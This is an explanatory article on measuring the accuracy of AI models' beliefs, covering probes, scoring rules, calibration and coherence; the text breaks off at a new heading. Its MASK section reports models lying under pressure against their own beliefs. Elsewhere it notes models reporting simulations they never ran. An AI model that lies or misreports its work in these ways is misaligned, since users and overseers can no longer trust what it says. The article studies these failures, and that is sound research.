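# Measuring the accuracy of AI systems' beliefs, and how belief accuracy relates to behaviour in new situations

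## What is a belief in an AI system, and what makes it accurate?

An AI system that answers questions or makes decisions relies, or seems to rely, on a picture of the world. Measuring the accuracy of its beliefs means estimating what it takes to be true, and how confidently, and comparing that with the facts. The study of belief in AI systems borrows from philosophical debates about the nature of belief and from statistical methods for scoring forecasts. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

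A belief, for the purpose of measurement, is a state of a system that represents the world as being a certain way and guides what the system predicts, says or does. A credence is a belief held to a degree, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers can't observe either one directly, in people or in machines, so they estimate them, using methods that sometimes give different results. A stated belief is the answer a model gives when asked. A probed belief is what a classifier trained on the model's internal activity detects. An inferred belief is the credence that best explains the model's decisions.

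The accuracy of an AI system's beliefs matters mainly because people want to know how the system will act in untested situations. Accurate beliefs can reasonably be expected to help it cope better there, but this needs separate evidence, because a system can act on false beliefs and can also carry correct information that has no influence on what it does.

### Language models, activations and probes

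A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "Mike Trout plays for the". A model that has learned something about baseball might give "Angels" a high probability of coming next. To write longer text, the program selects a likely token, adds it to the end and computes the probabilities again.

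The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer changes a token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. How the lists change depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. In pre-training, a computer gives the model the start of a passage and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The weights normally stay fixed once people use the model, but the activations differ for every text.

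A linear probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, whose only input is an activation from the model. It multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1. In symbols, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w the coefficients, b the constant and σ the sigmoid function, which does the mapping. To make a truth probe, researchers feed the model statements that they have labelled true or false and adjust w and b until p is close to the labels. Whether p is the model's credence or only something researchers can extract from its activations depends on what a belief is.

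### Belief as what best predicts action

One family of answers, interpretationism, ties belief to the prediction of behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. A player who knows the program can follow its instructions, which Dennett called the design stance. In principle, a player could also trace the machine's electrical state, which is the physical stance. Neither was practical against the best chess computers of the day, but a player could still predict their moves by assuming that the machine had certain information and goals, and asking which move would be most rational given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and considered it a small step to call the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires".

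He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs, and the predictions are the same whether or not one uses that word. But he insisted that the computer must do more than store the information. Someone who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its contents only in a weak sense, and possessing information in that sense would not explain a chess move.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025), quoted by Smolin and Wilder (2026) in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein calls this view "objective interpretationism" and rejects the suggestion that beliefs and desires in this sense are not really mental states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like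 Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

This account may demand too little. A clock is highly predictable but has no beliefs, and Wilder accepts in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* that predictability alone doesn't show that a system has beliefs. He thinks it is a worse problem that any behaviour fits some sufficiently strange combination of beliefs and desires. For example, a chess program that throws away its queen is rational if it wants to lose. Wilder's solution is to fix a standard of rationality in advance, and decision theory supplies one. Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, and those probabilities can count as its beliefs. This gives the account enough empirical content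 for Smolin and Wilder to build a statistical test on it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the probabilities match the world, so a coherent agent can still have inaccurate beliefs.

### Belief as an internal state that meets certain standards

Under the other main account, researchers look for belief inside the system. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) starts from the difficulty of testing a language model's beliefs through its choices. An economist can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. At the time, models also produced little behaviour to interpret other than text. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model, and they have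 no comparable access to a person.

Part of that reasoning is now out of date, because Smolin and Wilder have inferred credences from models' choices about medical screening and from a game of hidden roles, with no payment involved. An internal measure would still be worth having, if only because it could reveal a state that a model neither reports nor acts on in the tests at hand.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, all of them matters of degree.

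The first standard is *accuracy*, which means that what a researcher decodes from the representation should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If true beliefs do not help explain a model's success, there is little point in ascribing beliefs to it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a developer who controls the training data could deceive a model thoroughly, but they judged reasonableness much harder to test than truth. Accuracy tests need questions with settled answers, but on such questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Early truth probes passed accuracy tests of this kind and then failed on simple negated sentences.

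*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs agree with one another. A model that gives high credence to "Paris is in France" should give low credence to its negation, and rephrasing a sentence should change nothing. The same measurement should also work on logical combinations of sentences. Researchers can check all this without knowing the answers, because the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd whatever the count. The trouble is that too many things are coherent. Take any property P of a sentence x, say that most people believe it. By the rules of probability,

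Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1,

so a probe that has latched on to "true and widely believed" passes this check as easily as one that has found truth.

*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard serves the researcher. A model could track truth with a different code for each topic, and it would in a sense have beliefs. But no one could use a probe trained on known facts to learn what the model believes about unknown ones.

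*Use* requires the model to draw on the representation when producing its output. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier shown why this matters with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast very well by reversing every tip. The forecasts rest entirely on information from the uncle, but the uncle does not believe them, since he buys shares according to his tips. Similarly, a probe may use information from inside a model to produce accurate answers that the model does not believe. To test for use, researchers alter the representation and observe the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood leads it to recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. General tests are harder to design because accurate beliefs help both a model that aims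 to inform and one that aims to deceive, and the two will behave quite differently.

If a state must be accurate to count as a belief, studying whether beliefs are accurate seems circular. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by requiring accuracy only on easy questions. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language assumes that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't start by assuming the same about monetary policy. A method that works on easy questions can then be used to find false beliefs on hard ones. This step relies on uniformity, and Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against it. In one study, the direction that separated activations for true statements from those for false statements differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

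The two accounts overlap. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, and the standard of use already makes behaviour part of the representational account. In practice, the accounts differ on what would count as a failure. For an interpretationist, it would not be a failure if no probe ever found a single truth signal, as long as the ascribed beliefs kept predicting what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be much less helpful to ascribe beliefs to a model that had no such representation.

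### Whether a next-word predictor can believe anything

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs whose accuracy could be measured. Bender and colleagues, in a 2021 passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning and no model of the world. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only works out which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. In his view, the model may contain knowledge as an encyclopaedia does, but saying that it "knows" something is a figure of speech, just as it is to say that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is.

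Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's purpose with how it achieves that purpose. An investor may care only about profit, but she uses beliefs about companies to make it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model that distinguishes true from false might predict text better than one that cannot, since much of what people write depends on facts about the world.

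The reply establishes only a possibility, and Levinstein and Herrmann claim no more than that. They cite models from evolutionary theory in which an organism gains nothing from accurate beliefs, or from having beliefs at all, and conclude that the question is largely empirical. They also do not resolve the sceptics' worry that a language model's internal variables may not amount to a model of the world. The encyclopaedia comparison relies on Dennett's distinction between storing information and possessing it. An encyclopaedia does nothing with the information it stores, so the comparison fails if experiments show that a model computes its answers from a representation of what is true.

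*Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024) gives a separate argument that ChatGPT is not a thinker, because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence. People also fall short of ideal rationality, so the strength of this argument depends on how much irrationality a thinker can show. The premise about evidence could also be false of later systems. All of these disputes can be addressed without first having a theory of consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution about ascribing phenomenal consciousness to language models than about ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to them.

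### Scoring a credence

Once a researcher has estimated a model's credences, a proper scoring rule can measure their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the credence x in each claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty is therefore (1 − x)² for a true claim and x² for a false one, and a lower score is better. The logarithmic score uses a penalty of −ln x for a true claim and −ln(1 − x) for a false one.

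"Proper" means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the credence they really hold. With a credence of q and a report of x, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when x = q. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Under a penalty equal to the plain distance from the truth, someone who is 60% sure does best to report 100%.

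The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. A model that gives a true claim a credence of 0.01 gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, and lowering the credence to 0.0001 barely changes it. The same change doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 4.6 to 9.2, and that penalty has no upper limit. Pre-training normally uses the logarithmic score, applied to the next token. This pushes a model towards accurate probabilities for what a text will say, which can differ from what is true because texts contain errors.

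A small example shows the difference between accuracy and calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Suppose a model considers five true claims and five false ones, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to each true claim and 0.6 to each false one. Its Brier penalty is 0.04 on each true claim and 0.36 on each false claim, for an average of 0.20. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. On the logarithmic score, the model gets 0.57 and the forecaster 0.69. Lower is better on both scores, so the model does somewhat better than the forecaster.

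The average hides a great deal. To bring it out, statisticians group the claims by the probability that the model gave them and split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability given to a group of claims and the share of those claims that are true, so lower is better, despite the name. Here every claim at 0.8 was true and every claim at 0.6 was false, so reliability is ½(0.8 − 1)² + ½(0.6 − 0)² = 0.20. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, here ½(1 − 0.5)² + ½(0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of claims. It is the share that are true times the share that are false, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

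| Credences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for true claims, 0.6 for false | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 for true claims, 0 for false | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model separates true claims from false ones perfectly, but its calibration is bad. The forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these claims but has no idea which of them are true. Anyone who noticed the pattern in the model's credences could relabel 0.8 as 1 and 0.6 as 0 and get a perfect score. But a user who treats every credence above 0.5 as a "yes" will accept all ten claims and be wrong about half. How accurate this model's beliefs are therefore depends partly on whether we care about the information it carries or the credences it would act on. Brier scores from different question sets are also hard to compare,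 because uncertainty differs between sets. If 90% of the claims in a set are true, a forecaster who always says 0.9 scores 0.09 while knowing nothing about any particular claim.

A model's credences can be coherent without being accurate, as when it gives 0.9 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.1 to the negation. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any next-word predictor must give incoherent probabilities when someone prompts it for forecasts. A bettor could then offer it a set of bets that are each fair by its own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. If he is right, perfect coherence is out of reach, but Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make the notion of belief useful, and slightly incoherent credences can still be very accurate.

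A model is honest when it says what it believes, even if the belief is false, and dishonest when it denies something it correctly believes. Scoring a model's statements therefore measures the accuracy of its beliefs only to the extent that the statements express them. Tests of lying have to assume some independent way to tell what a model believes, as Smolin and Wilder observe about MASK, a benchmark that judges whether models lie.

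### Behaviour in new situations is a disposition

Behavioural generalisation is the way a model's behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in its training or testing. A list of what the model has done cannot settle what it would do in such situations. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the capabilities and propensities of AI systems to the fragility of glass. An unbroken wine glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough. To measure fragility, an engineer strikes glasses of the same kind with different amounts of force and records how often they break.

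In their notation, the quantity of interest is p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the context and properties θ of the system. For a capability, the relevant features are those that make the task harder. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as a prompt that frames a harmful act as justified. A test score averages over whatever contexts the test contains. For example, two systems might each get 80 out of 100 sums right on a test with 80 short sums and 20 long ones. If one solves every short sum and no long ones, while the other makes mistakes at random on a fifth of all sums, then on a test of only long sums the first would score zero and the second about 80%.

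Voudouris and colleagues argue that adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, has a similar weakness. It samples a tiny, deliberately chosen region of contexts, so its results don't show whether a failure needs contrived provocation or would occur routinely. They acknowledge a large gap in their own approach, which is that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features of a context matter for AI systems. Without such a theory, it is hard even to say how new a situation is. A system's beliefs, if it has any, would be among the properties in θ, and knowing them might help to predict p(v | π, θ) outside the tested range.

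### Weights, instances and personas

A belief might belong to a model, to one instance of it, or to a persona it adopts. The same weights run in millions of conversations, and an instance is one such run, made up of the weights and the text currently in the context. A persona is a character the model may adopt within an instance, such as a cautious doctor or a conspiracy theorist. Wilder asks how to describe a model whose personas contradict each other. We could treat the model as a platform that simulates several agents, each with consistent beliefs, or as a single agent underlying the personas. On the second view, the contradictions may count against the claim that the model has coherent beliefs at all.

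Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, such as how likely a player in a game was to be the hidden werewolf. They then sampled several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a single case was associated with which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Evidence from one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, so instances with the same weights tended to share beliefs. However, evidence from the same piece of reasoning generally predicted answers better.

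What a measurement means depends on whether the belief is ascribed to a model's weights or to a single instance. If half the instances of a model give a claim a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.3, the average of 0.6 is not the credence that any instance acted on. Evidence in a prompt can change an instance's credence without changing the weights, whereas further training changes the weights used in every later conversation. Activations exist only when the weights run on some text, so a probe always measures an instance. A researcher who wants to ascribe a belief to the weights has to find it across many different contexts.

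## How accurate are the beliefs that models state?

The simplest way to estimate what a model believes is to ask it. Asking works even when a developer keeps the weights private, and researchers can score the answers against the facts. But the form of the question affects the answer, so a model can appear to hold different credences in the same claim.

### Four ways of asking

True-or-false and multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but they don't record how confident the model is, and irrelevant details of the format can change its answer. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which reordering the options moved scores by ten percentage points or more on several benchmarks. Changing the numbering of the options had a similar effect.

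A researcher can get a credence directly by asking a model for a verbal probability, such as a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that an answer is right. But the number is generated text, and the model may have learned to produce numbers that people tend to write or approve of. Some models give nearly every answer a number above 90, which does little to help users decide which answers to check.

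If the weights are open, the researcher can also read the probability the model assigns to an answer token, such as "true" or "B". But even a model that would almost always give the same answer may spread its probability over "Paris", "The" and "It's", since all three could begin a correct reply. Mondal and colleagues also point to evidence that the most probable first token can differ from the answer the model goes on to write.

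Finally, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 14 of 20 are "true", the estimate is 0.7. This share depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours probable tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gives "true" 0.6 and "false" 0.4 will answer "true" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5 and almost always near 0. Samples may also agree because the model makes the same mistake every time. If the model gives its answers one after another in a single text, the early ones can influence the rest. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that answer probabilities drifted at first under this kind of repetition.

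### Accuracy and calibration on factual questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. Independent tests of recent models have had mixed results.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy for models from six developers. When the evidence was easy to find, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5, but only 83% were right. Burying the evidence made little difference. There were 118 such answers, with an average confidence of 98.4, and 81% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

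Proper scoring rules penalise this gap heavily, even though it looks modest. Suppose for simplicity that each of the 123 answers had the average confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score would then be 0.166, worse than the 0.142 it would get by stating 83%, its actual accuracy, every time. Its logarithmic score would be 0.73, worse than the 0.69 of a forecaster who always says 50%, because the model is almost certain even when it is wrong.

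Other models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, where lower is better, to grade the probabilities that models stated on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Two models beat the benchmark's human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better. *ConfidenceBench* describes Opus 4.6 as the best-calibrated model, though a low Brier score also reflects knowing more of the answers. Opus 4.6's stated confidence was lower than its accuracy on all four types of question.

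The same model seems overconfident on harder material. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, chosen partly because leading models of the time got them wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the benchmark, then ran each model five times on every question. Calibration error here summarises, in percentage points, the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

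| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, revised (%) | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 45 | 43.3 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 55 | 38.8 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 40 | 46.8 | 32 |

Calibration error fell as accuracy rose, as one would expect from overconfident models. Some of the overconfidence on the original benchmark therefore came from faults in the benchmark. On the revised questions alone, Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, and its calibration error fell from 59 to 27 points. An error of 32 points on the full set is still large. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on one set of questions and apparently overconfident on another, so a single calibration figure is weak evidence of how far to trust its confidence on a third.

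Stated confidence can be useful even when its level is wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It also stated a probability of success for each. An audit removed 13 conjectures, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that in a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. AUROC does not measure calibration, since dividing every probability by ten would leave it unchanged.

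### Probabilities that do not add up

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple example of incoherence, in which an agent assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. Suppose that, for each outcome, the agent is willing to pay its stated probability for a ticket worth 1 if that outcome occurs. It pays 1.10 for both tickets and gets back 1, so it loses 0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

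The incoherence also makes the credences less accurate. The average Brier penalty for credences of 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.205 if the first outcome occurs and 0.305 if it does not. Lowering both credences by 0.05 makes them add up to 1 and reduces the penalties to 0.2025 and 0.3025, a tiny improvement in either case. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a general proof that for any incoherent set of judgements there is a coherent set closer to the truth.

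They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. One of their tests relies on the identity

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold but not rainy, so the probabilities of those two cases should add up to the probability of a rainy or cold day. The models' answers broke identities like this in much the same pattern as people's do. When the identities were written as sums that should equal zero, the totals were further from zero the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

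Zhu and Griffiths think that a pull towards 0.5 in every answer could explain this. In their preferred account, a model with an underlying credence θ in effect draws N samples from it and combines them with a prior of strength β, so its average answer is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). With N = 8 and β = 1, that is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying credences are 0.3 for rainy, 0.2 for cold but not rainy, and 0.5 for rainy or cold. These are coherent, but the model's average answers will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two add up to 0.60 when they should add up to the third. If this account is right, a model can give incoherent answers even when its underlying credences are coherent, because the distortion occurs only when it answers.

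Newer models give much more consistent probabilities when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues used questions about future events to test three rules: the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1, a broad event should get at least as much probability as a narrower one inside it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each rule. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions together in one chat, Gemini broke the rules in 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in 1.

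Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation shared across chats. Alternatively, a model may adjust later numbers to fit earlier ones in the same chat. After giving an event a probability of 0.6, it can subtract to get 0.4 for the negation without having any view about the event. Coherence within a chat is therefore weak evidence of an underlying credence. Incoherence doesn't rule one out, because, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, a decision maker can really hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

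A model should also update its credences consistently when it receives new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 chance of having a disease, and estimates that a symptom occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. By Bayes' theorem, its credence after learning that the patient has the symptom should be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. If the model states 0.7, its new credence is inconsistent with its earlier estimates.

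Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, looked for conflicts of this kind by comparing models' updates with the updates required by the models' own stated priors and likelihoods. They call the deviation from a Bayesian update the information processing gap. Some ways of having a model take in evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better performance on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong in some respects. In the example, if the model had misjudged how common the symptom is, 0.7 might well be closer to the truth than 0.43, and forcing the model to be coherent with its own bad estimates could make it less accurate.

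It is unclear whether larger models are generally more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models came closer to Bayesian updating. But *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) found that size alone did not make beliefs more consistent as a text grew longer, whereas further training on code and mathematics did. Coherence can also decline over long interactions, as in the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), where models' stated updates matched Bayesian ones less closely as play went on.

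Models state much more accurate probabilities when they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins and put all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Models were far from the correct result when they answered immediately, but came close when they reasoned first. In a harder version that required simulation, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian reasoner. A probability calculated this way can be very accurate, but it may not correspond to any credence the model had beforehand.

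### What models say about dice and how they complete the sentence

Mondal and colleagues directly compared two of these ways of asking. They had models choose, from a list of options, the probability that a fair die lands on a particular face. They also gave the models an unfinished text that said a die was equally likely to land on any face and ended with "The die lands on face". They call the probabilities that a model gave to the possible next numbers its revealed belief.

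When asked, the large models nearly always chose the right odds for a single die, but their completions tended to favour face 1. In models not fine-tuned for conversation, the largest error on any one face averaged 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the model. An error of 0.10 on a six-sided die could mean that a face with a true chance of 17% gets 27%. Fine-tuning did not reduce the skew, and mentioning the result of an earlier, independent roll generally made it worse. However, when the text revealed that the result was even, for example, the models' completions gave odd numbers almost no probability, although many models failed the multiple-choice version of this problem.

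These were all open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, later found a similar initial bias with coins, but the models they tested broadly followed Bayesian updating once given a series of flips.

Completion probabilities are predictions about text, and people who write about dice may not choose their examples evenly. The skewed completions therefore don't prove that the model believes the dice are biased and has merely learned to say the correct answer. Someone who usually says "seven" when asked for a random number does not think that sevens come up more often. But anyone who used such a model to simulate dice would get biased rolls. Whether the skew is a belief about dice depends on whether it affects anything else the model does.

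### Separating honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that distinguishes false beliefs from lies.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, for instance drafting a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If these neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief. Otherwise, it treats the neutral answer as the model's belief and compares that belief with both the truth and the statement made under pressure.

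| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Belief accurate? | Statement honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the model's answer is intended to mislead but happens to be true. A test that scored only the answer given under pressure would give the model a perfect score.

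Among the models with published lying rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 in 63.0%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more computation generally had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, more likely to contradict them.

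MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can also score higher by being evasive or having no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73%, yet no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Another language model interprets the answers, and its verdicts matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. One of MASK's six types of example has no neutral question. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt supplies the facts in those cases, so the test must assume that the model believes them.

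### Does neutral questioning reveal a belief?

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. This definition makes beliefs practical to test, but a neutral question is still a prompt, and the answer might be only a response to that prompt rather than evidence of a belief.

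The MASK paper gives two reasons to treat models' answers to neutral questions as evidence of their beliefs. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they had more stable beliefs. And when the researchers followed up GPT-4o's statements with a question designed to remove the pressure, its admissions and denials of lying matched MASK's classifications 83.6% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence because the follow-up is also a question without pressure. It shows that GPT-4o's unpressured answers tend to agree with one another, which they might do without expressing a belief.

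Questions about related facts are a better check. A model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should also correctly name the nearby river and the country a visitor would need to enter. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses this kind of consistency to estimate whether a correct answer belongs to a structured set of beliefs or stands alone. Another check is to push back on the answer. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* argues that a model should not give in to a user more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. If it did, its confidence would be a poor guide to how firmly it holds the answer.

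*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* gives some grounds for scepticism. In its guessing game, a model had to choose a target secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The target implied by its answers shifted during the game, so the answers apparently did not all come from one fixed choice. This is less worrying for ordinary facts, such as those about Paris, because training can store them in the model's weights. A secret choice made during a conversation may not be stored anywhere unless the model writes it down.

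Neutral questioning is least reliable where training has rewarded a particular answer. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to deny that it has some ability. The model may then give that denial in response to every neutral question, direct or indirect. MASK would record a consistent belief whether or not anything inside the model represents the denial as true. More neutral questions would not help, because the fine-tuning affects those answers too.

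## Can a model's beliefs be read from its activations?

A model trained to deny something may deny it whenever it is asked, however neutral the question. A truth probe could avoid this problem because it reads the model's activations rather than its answers. It is fairly easy to build a probe that works on one set of statements, but much harder to show that it measures a belief or that it will still work on other statements and in other conversations.

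### Building a truth probe

A researcher first collects clearly true and clearly false statements about things the model has very probably learned. Levinstein and Herrmann used a collection published by Azaria and Mitchell, which covers topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. It includes the true statement "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" and the false statement "The hyena has a freshwater habitat".

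The researcher then runs each statement through the model and records one activation, normally from the end of the statement, because the activation of an early token contains nothing about the words that follow. Choosing the layer is harder. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) narrowed the choice by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They had a Llama 2 model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The copies that had a large effect were those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the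 activations at the end of the statement held the model's assessment of the whole statement, so they trained their probes there.

One way to fit the probe p = σ(w·h + b) is logistic regression, in which a program searches for the w and b with the lowest logarithmic penalty. Another way, difference of means, needs no such search. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements to get μ₊ and those of the false statements to get μ₋, and sets

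θ = μ₊ − μ₋ and p = σ(θ·(h − μ)),

where μ is the average over all the statements. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, θ would be (2, 0) and the second number would have no effect on p. Researchers call θ, or w in a logistic regression, a truth direction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, difference of means carried over to new statements about as well as other methods, and its directions had more influence on what the model said. Logistic regression can tilt away from the direction that encodes truth if another feature overlaps with it, because the tilt separates the training statements by a wider margin.

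Finally, the researcher tests the probe on a topic it was not trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model from Meta, using small neural networks as probes. With activations from the last layer, accuracy ranged from 72% on animals and companies to 97% on capital cities, though the statements about capitals overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.

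Measuring the accuracy of a model's beliefs requires a probe that can detect false ones. But probes are trained to match labels, which can differ from what the model believes. If the training set includes a false statement that the model believes, the "false" label trains the probe to classify that belief as disbelief. This is another reason to train probes only on easy facts.

### Contrast-consistent search

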